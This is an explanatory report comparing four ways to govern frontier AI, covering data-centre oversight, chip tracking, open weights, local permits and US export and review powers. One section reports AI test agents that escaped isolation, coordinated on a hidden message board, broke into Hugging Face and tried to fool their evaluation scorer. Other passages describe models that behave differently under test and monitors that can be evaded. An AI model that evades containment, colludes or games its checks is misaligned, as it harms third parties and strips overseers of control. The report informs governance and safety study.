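# Four ways to govern advanced AI: state scrutiny of data centres, open release of models, local authority, and a market for safety

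## What are the four options, and how can they be compared?

The governance of advanced AI is the set of rules, institutions and habits by which people decide how to build and use the most capable AI systems. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field, includes norms and processes as well as laws, and local arrangements as well as global ones. There are four broad options. A central government can watch the data centres where companies build AI and decide what those companies may release. Developers can publish their models for anyone to download, so that nobody controls the technology alone. Towns and counties can decide what companies may build on their land. Customers, insurers and investors can pay only for safe systems.

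All four options concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable in existence at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can write text, program and operate a computer instead of doing a single job. Each model contains a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, software runs huge amounts of data through the network and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question. Both take compute, the processing power of specialised chips, which engineers measure in chip-hours or in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). Anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run the model and alter it, which is why much of the argument about governance is about who holds them.

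Alignment, the degree to which a model pursues what its developers and users intend, is hard to measure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, notes that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over.

### From chips to customers

GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model since overtaken by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, is a convenient example to follow. OpenAI first needed chips to make it, and used Nvidia's GB200 systems, according to OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*. The first stage of training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of chips for weeks or months. Nvidia's chief executive put the number at 100,000 for GPT-6 Astra, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. A central government can already act at this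 stage by deciding who may buy the chips.

Epoch AI's *Data centers* defines an AI data centre as one or more neighbouring buildings that share an owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. The one where OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 is in Abilene, Texas. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts its capacity at about 824 megawatts in November 2026, roughly the average electricity use of the city of San Diego. Local authorities can influence such a site before it is built, when a company needs land and permits. Once it is running, it is a large, fixed site that a central government can inspect. Epoch AI is a research group with no power to enter data centres, so it bases its estimates largely on satellite images, permits and company disclosures. It reckons that about 80% of these estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

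The next stage is training. Pre-training gives the model its broad knowledge, and post-training refines it with narrower data and rewards for good answers. Developers test the model between rounds and may use it inside the company long before any outsider sees it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies this internal use as something the public and policymakers know especially little about. A central government could demand reports or send inspectors at this stage, but neighbours and customers have no comparable access.

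The developer chooses at release whether to keep a model's weights or publish them. OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-5.5 and sells access, so every request runs on hardware that OpenAI or its partners control. Open release would have let anyone run a copy on their own hardware. Governments also intervene at this stage. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 after the US administration had asked it to delay. The release followed what its chief executive, Sam Altman, described to Axios as a collaborative back-and-forth that led to many changes (*OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026).

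The market's influence through customers comes last, and customers can't always buy the whole model. When AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, began selling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, only a small group of customers got Claude Mythos 5, the same model without its safety classifiers (filters that catch dangerous requests). Investors have influence much earlier, because somebody has to finance the chips and the building.

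### The case for each option

State scrutiny of data centres responds to the fear that AI systems will operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this, but by late August OpenAI was warning that existing models made such incidents possible. If the danger can arise before a model has any customers, someone with legal powers has to inspect the data centre. A company that slows down alone also loses ground to its rivals, whereas a government can slow all the companies under its jurisdiction at once. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 researchers and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI petitioned the US government to back an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development.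 The same powers would help against misuse, since a government that can hold back a model can also keep it from criminals.

Open release is meant to counter the concentration of power. If a handful of companies, or one government, hold the only copies of the most capable models, everyone else depends on their goodwill and prices. More than 20 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, made this argument in a July 2026 letter, which Lau and colleagues also describe. (Several signatories sell the hardware or cloud services on which open models run.) Outsiders who have a model's weights can study it, repair it and use it for their own defence. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) includes a passage in which Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also write that the safer future is one of broadly distributed power. But OpenAI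 does not release the weights of its leading models, so supporting wide access does not necessarily mean supporting open weights.

The case for local authority rests on how data centres affect the places where they are built. Amazon's site near New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic's Claude models run, covers 1,200 acres of former farmland. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reports that construction began in September 2024 and that seven of 30 planned buildings were running within seven months. The neighbours live with the construction and share power and water with the site, while most of the people who use the models live elsewhere. A county board can weigh these effects without a theory of AI, and its members have to face the people affected. How severe the effects are depends on the site. OpenAI expects the sealed cooling system at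 Abilene to use about as much water in a year as a medium-sized office building, though that is the company's own forecast and covers only cooling water.

A market for safety would rely on people who already pay for AI. A bank will not hand its accounts to an agent it cannot trust, an insurer that expects claims will raise its premium, and an investor who fears a lawsuit will want to see test results. This option addresses misuse and malfunction in products on sale, and it appeals because nobody has to wait for a legislature. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, points out that firms have technical expertise and know their own operations from the inside, so letting them devise their own checks may be more feasible than maintaining a large corps of government auditors. Buyers and insurers can reward the firms that devise good checks.

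A country can combine these options. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposes a categorical ban on open-weight models but wants mandatory safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, which would combine state oversight with open release. A government could also require audits and leave insurers to act on the results. But some combinations work badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that nobody can recall open weights after release and that users can remove their safeguards more easily, so a regulator who later changes course can do little about a model that is already out.

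### The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, and had deliberately left off the safeguards included in its customers' versions. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, which played the leading role. The agents were supposed to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research counted about 1,200 agents on the improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined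 the attack.

No person told the agents to break into Hugging Face. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to get the solutions to the test. METR and Redwood Research, who read the agents' recorded reasoning, concluded instead that the agents could already produce the answers by cheating, and broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The effort was wasted because OpenAI's scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

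OpenAI had several chances to notice. Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Axios is the source for the June alert (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026), Forlini for the July 17 enquiry, and the software developer Simon Willison for the July 20 exchange (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

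| Date (2026) | What happened, and who knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to the message board and let the evaluation continue. |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI opens a security incident. The leaders in charge do not know about the message board. |
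| July 8 | With the damaged service rebuilt and the tests running again, the agents set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | The intrusion at Hugging Face reaches its height. OpenAI is unaware of it. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent system has broken in. It does not know whose. |
| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion has touched its data. |
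| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation. |
| July 20 | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some credentials, hears that this has already happened, and realises that its own agents were the intruders. |
| July 21 | OpenAI tells the public. |

OpenAI said in its July 21 statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the July 19 alert, but the victim had already known about the activity for days.

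Axios reported that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts, which could have done far more damage. According to the disclosure, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but their guardrails blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Advocates of open release have cited this ever since.

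The two companies drew different lessons. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety. OpenAI promised stricter isolation, more monitoring and tighter control over who can access its weights.

### Five tests

Schiff sorts governance regimes by how centralised they are, how strictly anyone monitors and enforces them, how easily they adapt, who leads them and how wide a range of harms they cover. Those dimensions describe a regime. To judge how it would perform, five plainer questions are more useful:

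1. What can the people in charge see?
2. What can they stop?
3. How fast can they act?
4. Who answers for the result?
5. What happens when someone refuses to take part?

The ability to see what is happening comes first because everything else depends on it, and even the company that owns the machines can lack it. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but did not run them on these evaluations. It later calculated that the current version of those monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Outsiders start with much less visibility, and a lot depends on who employs them. Schiff compares aviation, where a United Nations agency sets standards for more than 190 countries and audits how well they oversee safety, with organic food, where private certifiers do much of the checking and producers have been able to choose favourable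 ones.

Seeing a problem does not stop it, as the on-call decision of June 27 showed. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own servers but could not shut them down at the source. A county board can refuse a data centre a building permit but have no say over the model that will run inside. Each option gives somebody a different way to intervene, but it may apply at the wrong stage between the supply of chips and the delivery of AI to customers. A rule that applied only at release, for example, would have missed a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

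Speed matters both in responding to incidents and in keeping rules up to date. According to Willison's timeline, the agents gained administrator access to several of Hugging Face's clusters in under 13 hours. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. No legislature or planning board works that fast, but none needs to if it has set the rules beforehand. Those rules can become outdated, however. Schiff recalls that European officials had worked on AI for years, but most were unprepared when generative AI became popular in late 2022.

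It is still unsettled who is accountable for the incident. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, calling the attack foreseeable; OpenAI has called it a warning shot. Economists would call the harm to Hugging Face an externality, meaning a harm to people outside a transaction that the buyer and seller do not take into account. Officials can lose elections or court cases over such harms. Blame is less clear with an open model because the original developer, a stranger who altered the weights and the final user may all have contributed.

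Voluntary schemes tend to fail when someone refuses to take part or comply. Schiff gives the example of the Paris Agreement, under which countries set their own climate targets and may leave. Most have missed their targets. In AI, the one refusing might be a foreign government, a developer that moves to a friendlier county, or a buyer who prefers a cheaper product made with less care. Refusing may also be getting easier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two techniques that reduce the need for one huge site. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a stronger one, and in distributed training, the work is spread over several data centres. Both make it harder to govern AI by overseeing the largest data centres.

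## What can a government learn by scrutinising data centres?

A developer needs data, algorithms, skilled people and compute to build a frontier model, and compute is the easiest for an outsider to watch. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm to another machine and leave little trace, but chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, install and supply with electricity. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why lawmakers have settled on compute: large training runs use a noticeable amount of power, a government can stop a company from buying advanced chips, and lawmakers can write a number of FLOP into a rule. Compute is also easier to govern because very few companies can make the chips, so a rule that binds those suppliers affects nearly every buyer. Ansari thinks this advantage is already shrinking.

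### From FLOP to megawatts

The amount of computation in a training run determines roughly how large a site it needs. Take a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the threshold in California's law on frontier developers and about one and a half times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5. Nvidia's H100, an older chip, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, according to Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that they average 40% of that speed:

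10²⁶ FLOP ÷ (10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer with 29,000 chips could therefore finish in 100 days. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 40 megawatts.

The newer GB200 chips behind GPT-5.5 are faster. By Rahman's figures, a rack of 72 does 162 × 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 2.25 × 10¹⁵ per chip. The table repeats the calculation for this chip, assuming it needs twice as much power as an H100.

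| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Top speed (FLOP per second) | 10¹⁵ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ |
| Chip-days for 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 1.3 million |
| Chips for a 100-day run | 29,000 | 12,900 |
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.8 kW (assumed) |
| Power for the whole run | 40 MW | 36 MW |

Either run would use no more than a twentieth of the Abilene site's 824 megawatts. A developer with 100,000 of the newer chips, the number Nvidia's chief executive gave for GPT-6 Astra, would pass 10²⁶ FLOP in about 13 days. The European Union's threshold for extra duties is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of that size would need about 1,300 of the newer chips for 100 days and less than 4 megawatts. So a government that looks for very large sites will find the places where companies can build frontier models, but will miss some of the runs that its own laws cover.

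### Power meters and satellite images

Electricity companies already meter these sites, and infrared satellite images can reveal the waste heat of an undeclared one. Rahman concludes that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre, because it takes up too much land and uses too much power. Detection has become easier as training runs have grown. BLOOM, an open language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day in training, according to a figure Ansari cites. The 40-megawatt run above would use that much in under six minutes.

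An observer can learn very little from a power reading about what a data centre is computing. Like AI training, climate simulations and financial models can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often an observer would mistake them for it. He rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, but says it needs to be combined with other signals to identify AI.

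Environmental reporting has the same gap. H.R. 9183, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require environmental reports from data centres above a 50-megawatt threshold, but the reports would not cover workloads. A site built solely for either of the runs in the table would be too small to report, while a much larger one that only answered customers' questions would have to. The threshold may suit a law about water and electricity, but it was not designed to find dangerous training. A local cap on a site's power has a similar limit, since it restricts how much computing the owner can do but not what the computing is for.

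Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports as well as their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). With both figures, officials could spot when a company has imported more chips than its power use can account for.

### Counting and locating chips

A chip registry would go further by requiring owners to report which chips they hold and each time they transfer or scrap one. A regulator could then reverse the calculation above to work out the most computation a company could do. For example, a company with 3,000 GB200 chips cannot do 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, whatever it says about its plans. The registry would not show what the chips were doing, and it would miss unregistered chips. Rahman considers it one of the best defences against secret training, but it remains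 a proposal.

Registry entries can be false, so somebody also has to check that the chips are where the owner says. Nvidia announced on November 30, 2026 that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, must run its Fleet Intelligence program. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), each data-centre chip leaves the factory with a digital certificate. While the server is running, the program collects the chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs these readings with the certificate and sends them to Nvidia.

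The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If Nvidia's server sends a request and gets a signed reply two milliseconds later, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) confirms that Nvidia combines delay with other server readings to judge whether chips are at an authorised location.

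Nvidia's verification scheme is the most advanced chip-level check in use. It covers more than 100,000 chips, roughly enough for one frontier training run. Nvidia will also send people to customers' premises, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. But it has not said when neoclouds must comply, which chip generations the requirement covers or what will happen to a company that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). Nvidia also sells the chips it checks. It is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to its board and its chief executive, Jensen Huang.

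Smuggling is a problem for any such count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Singapore has charged a company director over the purchase of 917 servers that, prosecutors say, contained restricted Nvidia hardware. The case now involves five people and six companies. If each server held eight chips, a standard design, the total would be about 7,300, or a quarter of the H100s in the example. Huang used to say there was no evidence of diversion, but by December 3 CafeF was reporting that he had acknowledged some chips had gone to China.

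### Who is renting the chips?

A location check cannot show who is using a chip over the internet. The cloud provider is better placed to know, because it already records how many chips each customer uses and for how long for billing, and Ansari rates these records as usable today. A government could also make providers verify a customer's identity, owners and purpose, as banks do. Providers could track chip-hours and raise a warning when a customer nears a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data. However, each provider sees only its own share of a customer's work, and none sees what a company does on its own machines.

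The United States now has an export rule based on this kind of check. Its export controls already kept Chinese companies from buying certain advanced chips, but it was less clear whether those companies could rent the same chips in a third country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS (2026) reversed that position in November with a rule meant to stop companies from using data centres abroad to get around the controls.

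Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that gives large amounts of compute to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. The threshold is 12 million units of a US measure called total processing performance, equal to about 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence, and most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need one too, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

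At the speed assumed earlier, 750 H100s would take more than ten years to do 10²⁶ FLOP, and they would draw only about a megawatt. The rule therefore covers customers far too small to notice from satellite images or power bills, so it depends almost entirely on paperwork. Suppliers must obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who owns them. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that a data centre's failure to answer counts as a red flag, which the supplier must resolve before selling. This gives suppliers a reason to ask, though a false answer about ownership may be hard to spot. The rule's legal basis is also uncertain, because BIS had earlier supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently believing it needed one.

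### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips in South-East Asia. In three years it went from an inactive offshoot of a Chinese gaming company to one of Asia's biggest buyers of advanced US chips, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. US officials suspect it helped Chinese companies get around export controls, but Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer.

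The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. Also in June, US officials and Singaporean police checked a site and interviewed the chief executive. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* gives this timeline and reports that the authorities had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026. But a week later the department put Megaspeed, its parent company and several related firms on a trade blacklist, according to The New Indian Express' *Megaspeed*.

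Megaspeed gives a different account of the inspections, saying in December 2025 that BIS, the Malaysian trade ministry and Nvidia had all visited within six months and that none had found evidence of a violation. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China* quotes this statement and also cites trade records in which a Malaysian sister company bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment with Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026. Malaysia's prime minister says there is no evidence that any of the hardware left the country. Megaspeed hired a US law firm in November 2026 to inventory its chips, but it has not published how many it owns.

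After two years of investigation by several governments, it is still unclear from the public record whether chips left the region, whether Chinese companies used them there, or whether neither happened. A registry and regular location checks would have helped answer the first question. Answering the second requires reliable customer records, because an inspector can confirm that every chip is in its rack without learning who is logged in.

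### Recognising training from a chip's own readings

Even an honest customer list does not show what the chips are doing. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) tests whether a regulator could recognise training from telemetry, the routine readings a chip produces about itself. The study used nine readings a second, including power, temperature, memory use and the amount of data going in and out. None of these exposes the customer's data or the model's weights, and collecting them does not slow the chip down.

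The method works because training takes more computation than inference. A network produces an answer by passing data forward through its layers. During training, it also works backwards to calculate how each weight should change, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times the computation of inference on the same text. A developer can spread the extra energy use over time or reduce it by training less, but cannot eliminate it and still update the weights.

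Rahman and Tajdari recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, including training, inference and unrelated jobs such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They trained a classifier of 400 decision trees that vote on whether a half-minute of readings comes from training. It was right 98.2% of the time, missing about 1% of the training and wrongly flagging about 3% of everything else. At that rate, a regulator watching 1,000 chips doing permitted work could expect some 30 false alarms at any moment, though it could reduce them by setting a stricter threshold and accepting more misses.

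The researchers also tested whether the classifier could detect training that a developer was trying to hide. Over five rounds, they disguised training as something else and retrained the classifier on the disguises, ending up with 20 families of disguise. To see how it would cope with a new disguise, they trained it on all the families but one and tested it on the missing one. Its average accuracy on unseen disguises was 95.2% when the evader did not know how it worked. Where several data-centre chips worked together, it caught at least 99.6%, partly because the chips have to exchange data in recognisable patterns. Detection of unseen disguises was worst, at between 43% and 87%, when the evader had full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer infiltrating the regulator and stealing its software.

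These results are strong for data that is so easy to collect. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95%, but Ansari noted in April 2026 that nobody had systematically tested one against deliberate evasion. However, the largest machine in the new study had eight chips, while a frontier run uses tens of thousands. Larger runs should be easier to recognise because their chips exchange more data, but the study did not test this.

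The bigger problem is whether a government can trust the readings. The method could work now for a cloud company monitoring a tenant, because the company controls the machine. But if a government monitors the owner of the data centre, the owner could falsify the data. Rahman and Tajdari say that a regulator would need readings that the owner can't alter, a signed channel to send them through and protected monitoring software. A chip could also keep a tamper-proof count of its own FLOP. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build such features, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

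A perfect classifier would also have missed the danger in July, when agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test. Taking a test is inference, so the classifier would have correctly reported that nobody was training a model.

### What inspectors can see

A government could send inspectors into data centres to count chips, compare them with a registry and question staff. Rivals have allowed similar inspections before. Rahman points out that the United States and Russia inspected each other's nuclear facilities at short notice 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022. Unlike missiles, however, computations are not visible, and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, warns that an inspector standing next to a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools.

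One such tool is confidential computing, a set of features in recent Nvidia chips that isolates a computation and lets the hardware certify which software is running. The Oxford group thinks it can be used today on a limited scale for work that is not very sensitive, but that data centres would need much better security before using it for a company's most valuable models or a state's secret ones.

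Cryptography offers a stricter kind of proof. In November 2026 Anthropic and several partners published FlashProve, a prototype that proves that a particular model produced a particular reply. The company commits to a fixed set of weights, without revealing them, and can then attach a proof to any reply. Verifying a reply of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) takes about 17 seconds. An inspector could use this to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed a safety test. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could also help verify an agreed slowdown, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

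Proving an answer still takes roughly 72 to 94 times as much computing as producing it, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). No company will prove every reply at that rate, but proving one in a thousand, picked at random by an auditor, would add only 7% to 9% to the computing. The proof covers inference alone, so it would not show how the company had trained the model or what else was running in the building.

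Several other approaches to verification are at an earlier stage, including recomputing samples of a company's work and attaching independent sensors to its machines. More than 100 researchers compared these approaches at a meeting in May 2026 (*AViD Workshop 2026*, 2026). In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the costs, but they still urge the US government to develop verification tools now, because countries that distrust each other could not make an agreement without them.

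### Auditing how companies use their compute

A government may care less about any single computing job than about how a company divides its compute overall, such as whether most of it goes to answering customers or to building a more powerful model. Compute allocation disclosures, which are audited reports of how much compute goes to each use, would show this. The main proposal for them comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants frontier companies to slow down.

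Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on verified reports of how companies use their compute. If a government capped the compute that companies may use for research, or made them wait before using a new model internally, a company could break either rule on machines that the auditors did not know about. Auditors would therefore have to check both that the compute they can see is used as the company claims and that there is no other compute.

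In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out how this would work. The company logs every job, with the chips and time it used, who started it, and the model and data involved. It converts compute from different chips into a common unit and sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand, by whether they could make its models more capable. It then publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor verifies them. In one made-up example, a company puts 64% of its compute into capabilities research, 19% into serving customers and 4% into classifiers that look for misuse. Under an agreed slowdown, the share for capabilities research might fall to 20% and the share for serving customers rise to 51%.

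The sorting is the weak point, because a lot of safety research also makes models more useful. Dean and Larsen count any job that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it improves safety too, and admit that there are many borderline cases. The company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 jobs from the harmless category, picked at random in proportion to their compute. This would work well against large-scale cheating. If a tenth of the compute in that category were going to capabilities research, there would be a 96% chance that the sample included at least one such job. If the share were only 2%, the chance would be 45%. Even a sampled job would be noticed only if the company's own description made it look suspicious.

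Dean and Larsen do not think their basic scheme could verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that more robust auditing could keep the error to about 6%, even under such pressure. They base this figure on an analysis of possible attacks, not on experience with real audits. If it means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it reported. Even that would be much better than the present, when outsiders can only guess. Companies could start logging and publishing soon, but a trustworthy audit will take longer because it also depends on the chip counts and location checks described above.

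### Training spread over many sites

All of this is easier when a developer trains its model in one place. Rahman simulated a developer that spread the work over many small sites instead. He concludes that such a developer could exceed every existing or proposed limit on training compute without any single site being large enough to fall under the reporting rules that governments and researchers have suggested.

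Spreading a 10²⁵ FLOP training run across sites linked by ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as doing it in one place, and the hardware for a 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost billions of dollars. Rahman thinks this is unattractive for now but could become worthwhile if rules on large sites became strict. His results for the largest runs are uncertain because the biggest published run of this kind used about a two-hundredth of 10²⁶ FLOP. He also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI development, so he has more reason than most to want the gap closed.

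Rahman's remedies rely less on finding buildings. The strongest is a registry with location checks, because spreading the work out wastes compute and so requires more chips in total. He would also register any group of chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, as well as those above a speed limit, and estimates that this would raise the cost of a secret run of 10²⁵ FLOP by about half. Rewards for whistleblowers should work well against private companies, since hundreds of small sites need many staff, any of whom could talk. The US Securities and Exchange Commission already gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Against a foreign state, he expects whistleblowers to be of little use and rates registries and short-notice inspections as only moderately effective. He advises against slowing internet connections because that would burden everyone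 else.

### Better algorithms and longer thinking

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. Rahman uses an estimate that pre-training a model of the same quality takes about a third as much compute each year as it did the year before. If this continues, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to pre-train today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years, and the 12,900 chips in the earlier example would fall to about 1,400. A government with a fixed threshold would miss more and more models as capable as those it once thought worth watching, but if it kept lowering the threshold, it would eventually be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

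Models can also gain abilities after training. A developer can let a finished model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or give it tools and a memory. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the example of a task that would need a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP to answer in one pass. A model trained with a hundredth of that might manage the same task if it had enough computation at the time of use. The thresholds the paper examines, in Europe, the United States and Britain, count only the computation used in training.

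Heavy inference still happens on chips, so power meters, registries and customer records remain useful, but officials now have to ask what a company is doing with a model rather than how it built it. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor or restrict inference, 15 of which are based on existing commercial technology. Most would work through the company that runs the model, and he rates none as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself.

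## What powers do central governments now use over advanced AI?

Within two weeks in June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market and got OpenAI to hold back a third model, without using any law written for AI. These were the strongest American interventions of the year, and they did not involve monitoring data centres. Most other governments that act on frontier models also intervene when a company is about to offer a finished model to customers.

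### How US practice came to resemble licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability. On June 2 President Donald Trump responded with Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary review for such models. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* describes the steps. A developer approaches the government while the model is still in development. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, then measures how well the model can attack computer systems and uses a classified benchmark to decide whether it is a "covered frontier model". If so, the government gets access 30 days before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners". An earlier plan called for 90 days.

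The order does not define a trusted partner or limit how long the partners may have the model to themselves, so a developer and the government could in principle agree never to release it more widely. The test is also narrow, so a model that was poor at hacking but good at helping someone make a biological weapon might not count as covered.

The order expressly denies creating "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", in a clause quoted by the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The order also invokes no statute. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme with no basis in legislation.

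Ten days later, on June 12, the administration used powers that did have such a basis when the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. The public, including Americans, lost access to both. US export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national as an export even inside the United States. A company with millions of online customers cannot easily check their nationalities, which is probably why Anthropic could not block only foreign users. Both models were available again on July 1.

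OpenAI was the next to hold back a model. On June 26 it launched GPT-5.6 for a small group of partners and said that officials had asked for a limited start. It had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman wrote that the company had been planning open access. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, believes that the treatment of Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. That is plausible, but fear may not have been OpenAI's only motive. Just Security cites an OpenAI executive who said in June that the company would push for mandatory evaluations.

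This arrangement resembles licensing. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, think a bill that requires approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The government has shown that it can keep a model from the public, and one of the largest developers has waited for its consent. But a normal licensing authority publishes its requirements, decides within a set time and has to defend a refusal on appeal. The administration reportedly finished the framework for its reviews in early August and declined to publish it. Five Democratic senators asked about its "opaque standards" in a letter that the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) released on August 4, and the administration was still refusing to give details in early November. The leading developers may know the terms, because the order told officials to draw up the framework with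 them, but their smaller competitors and the public do not, which makes favouritism hard to detect.

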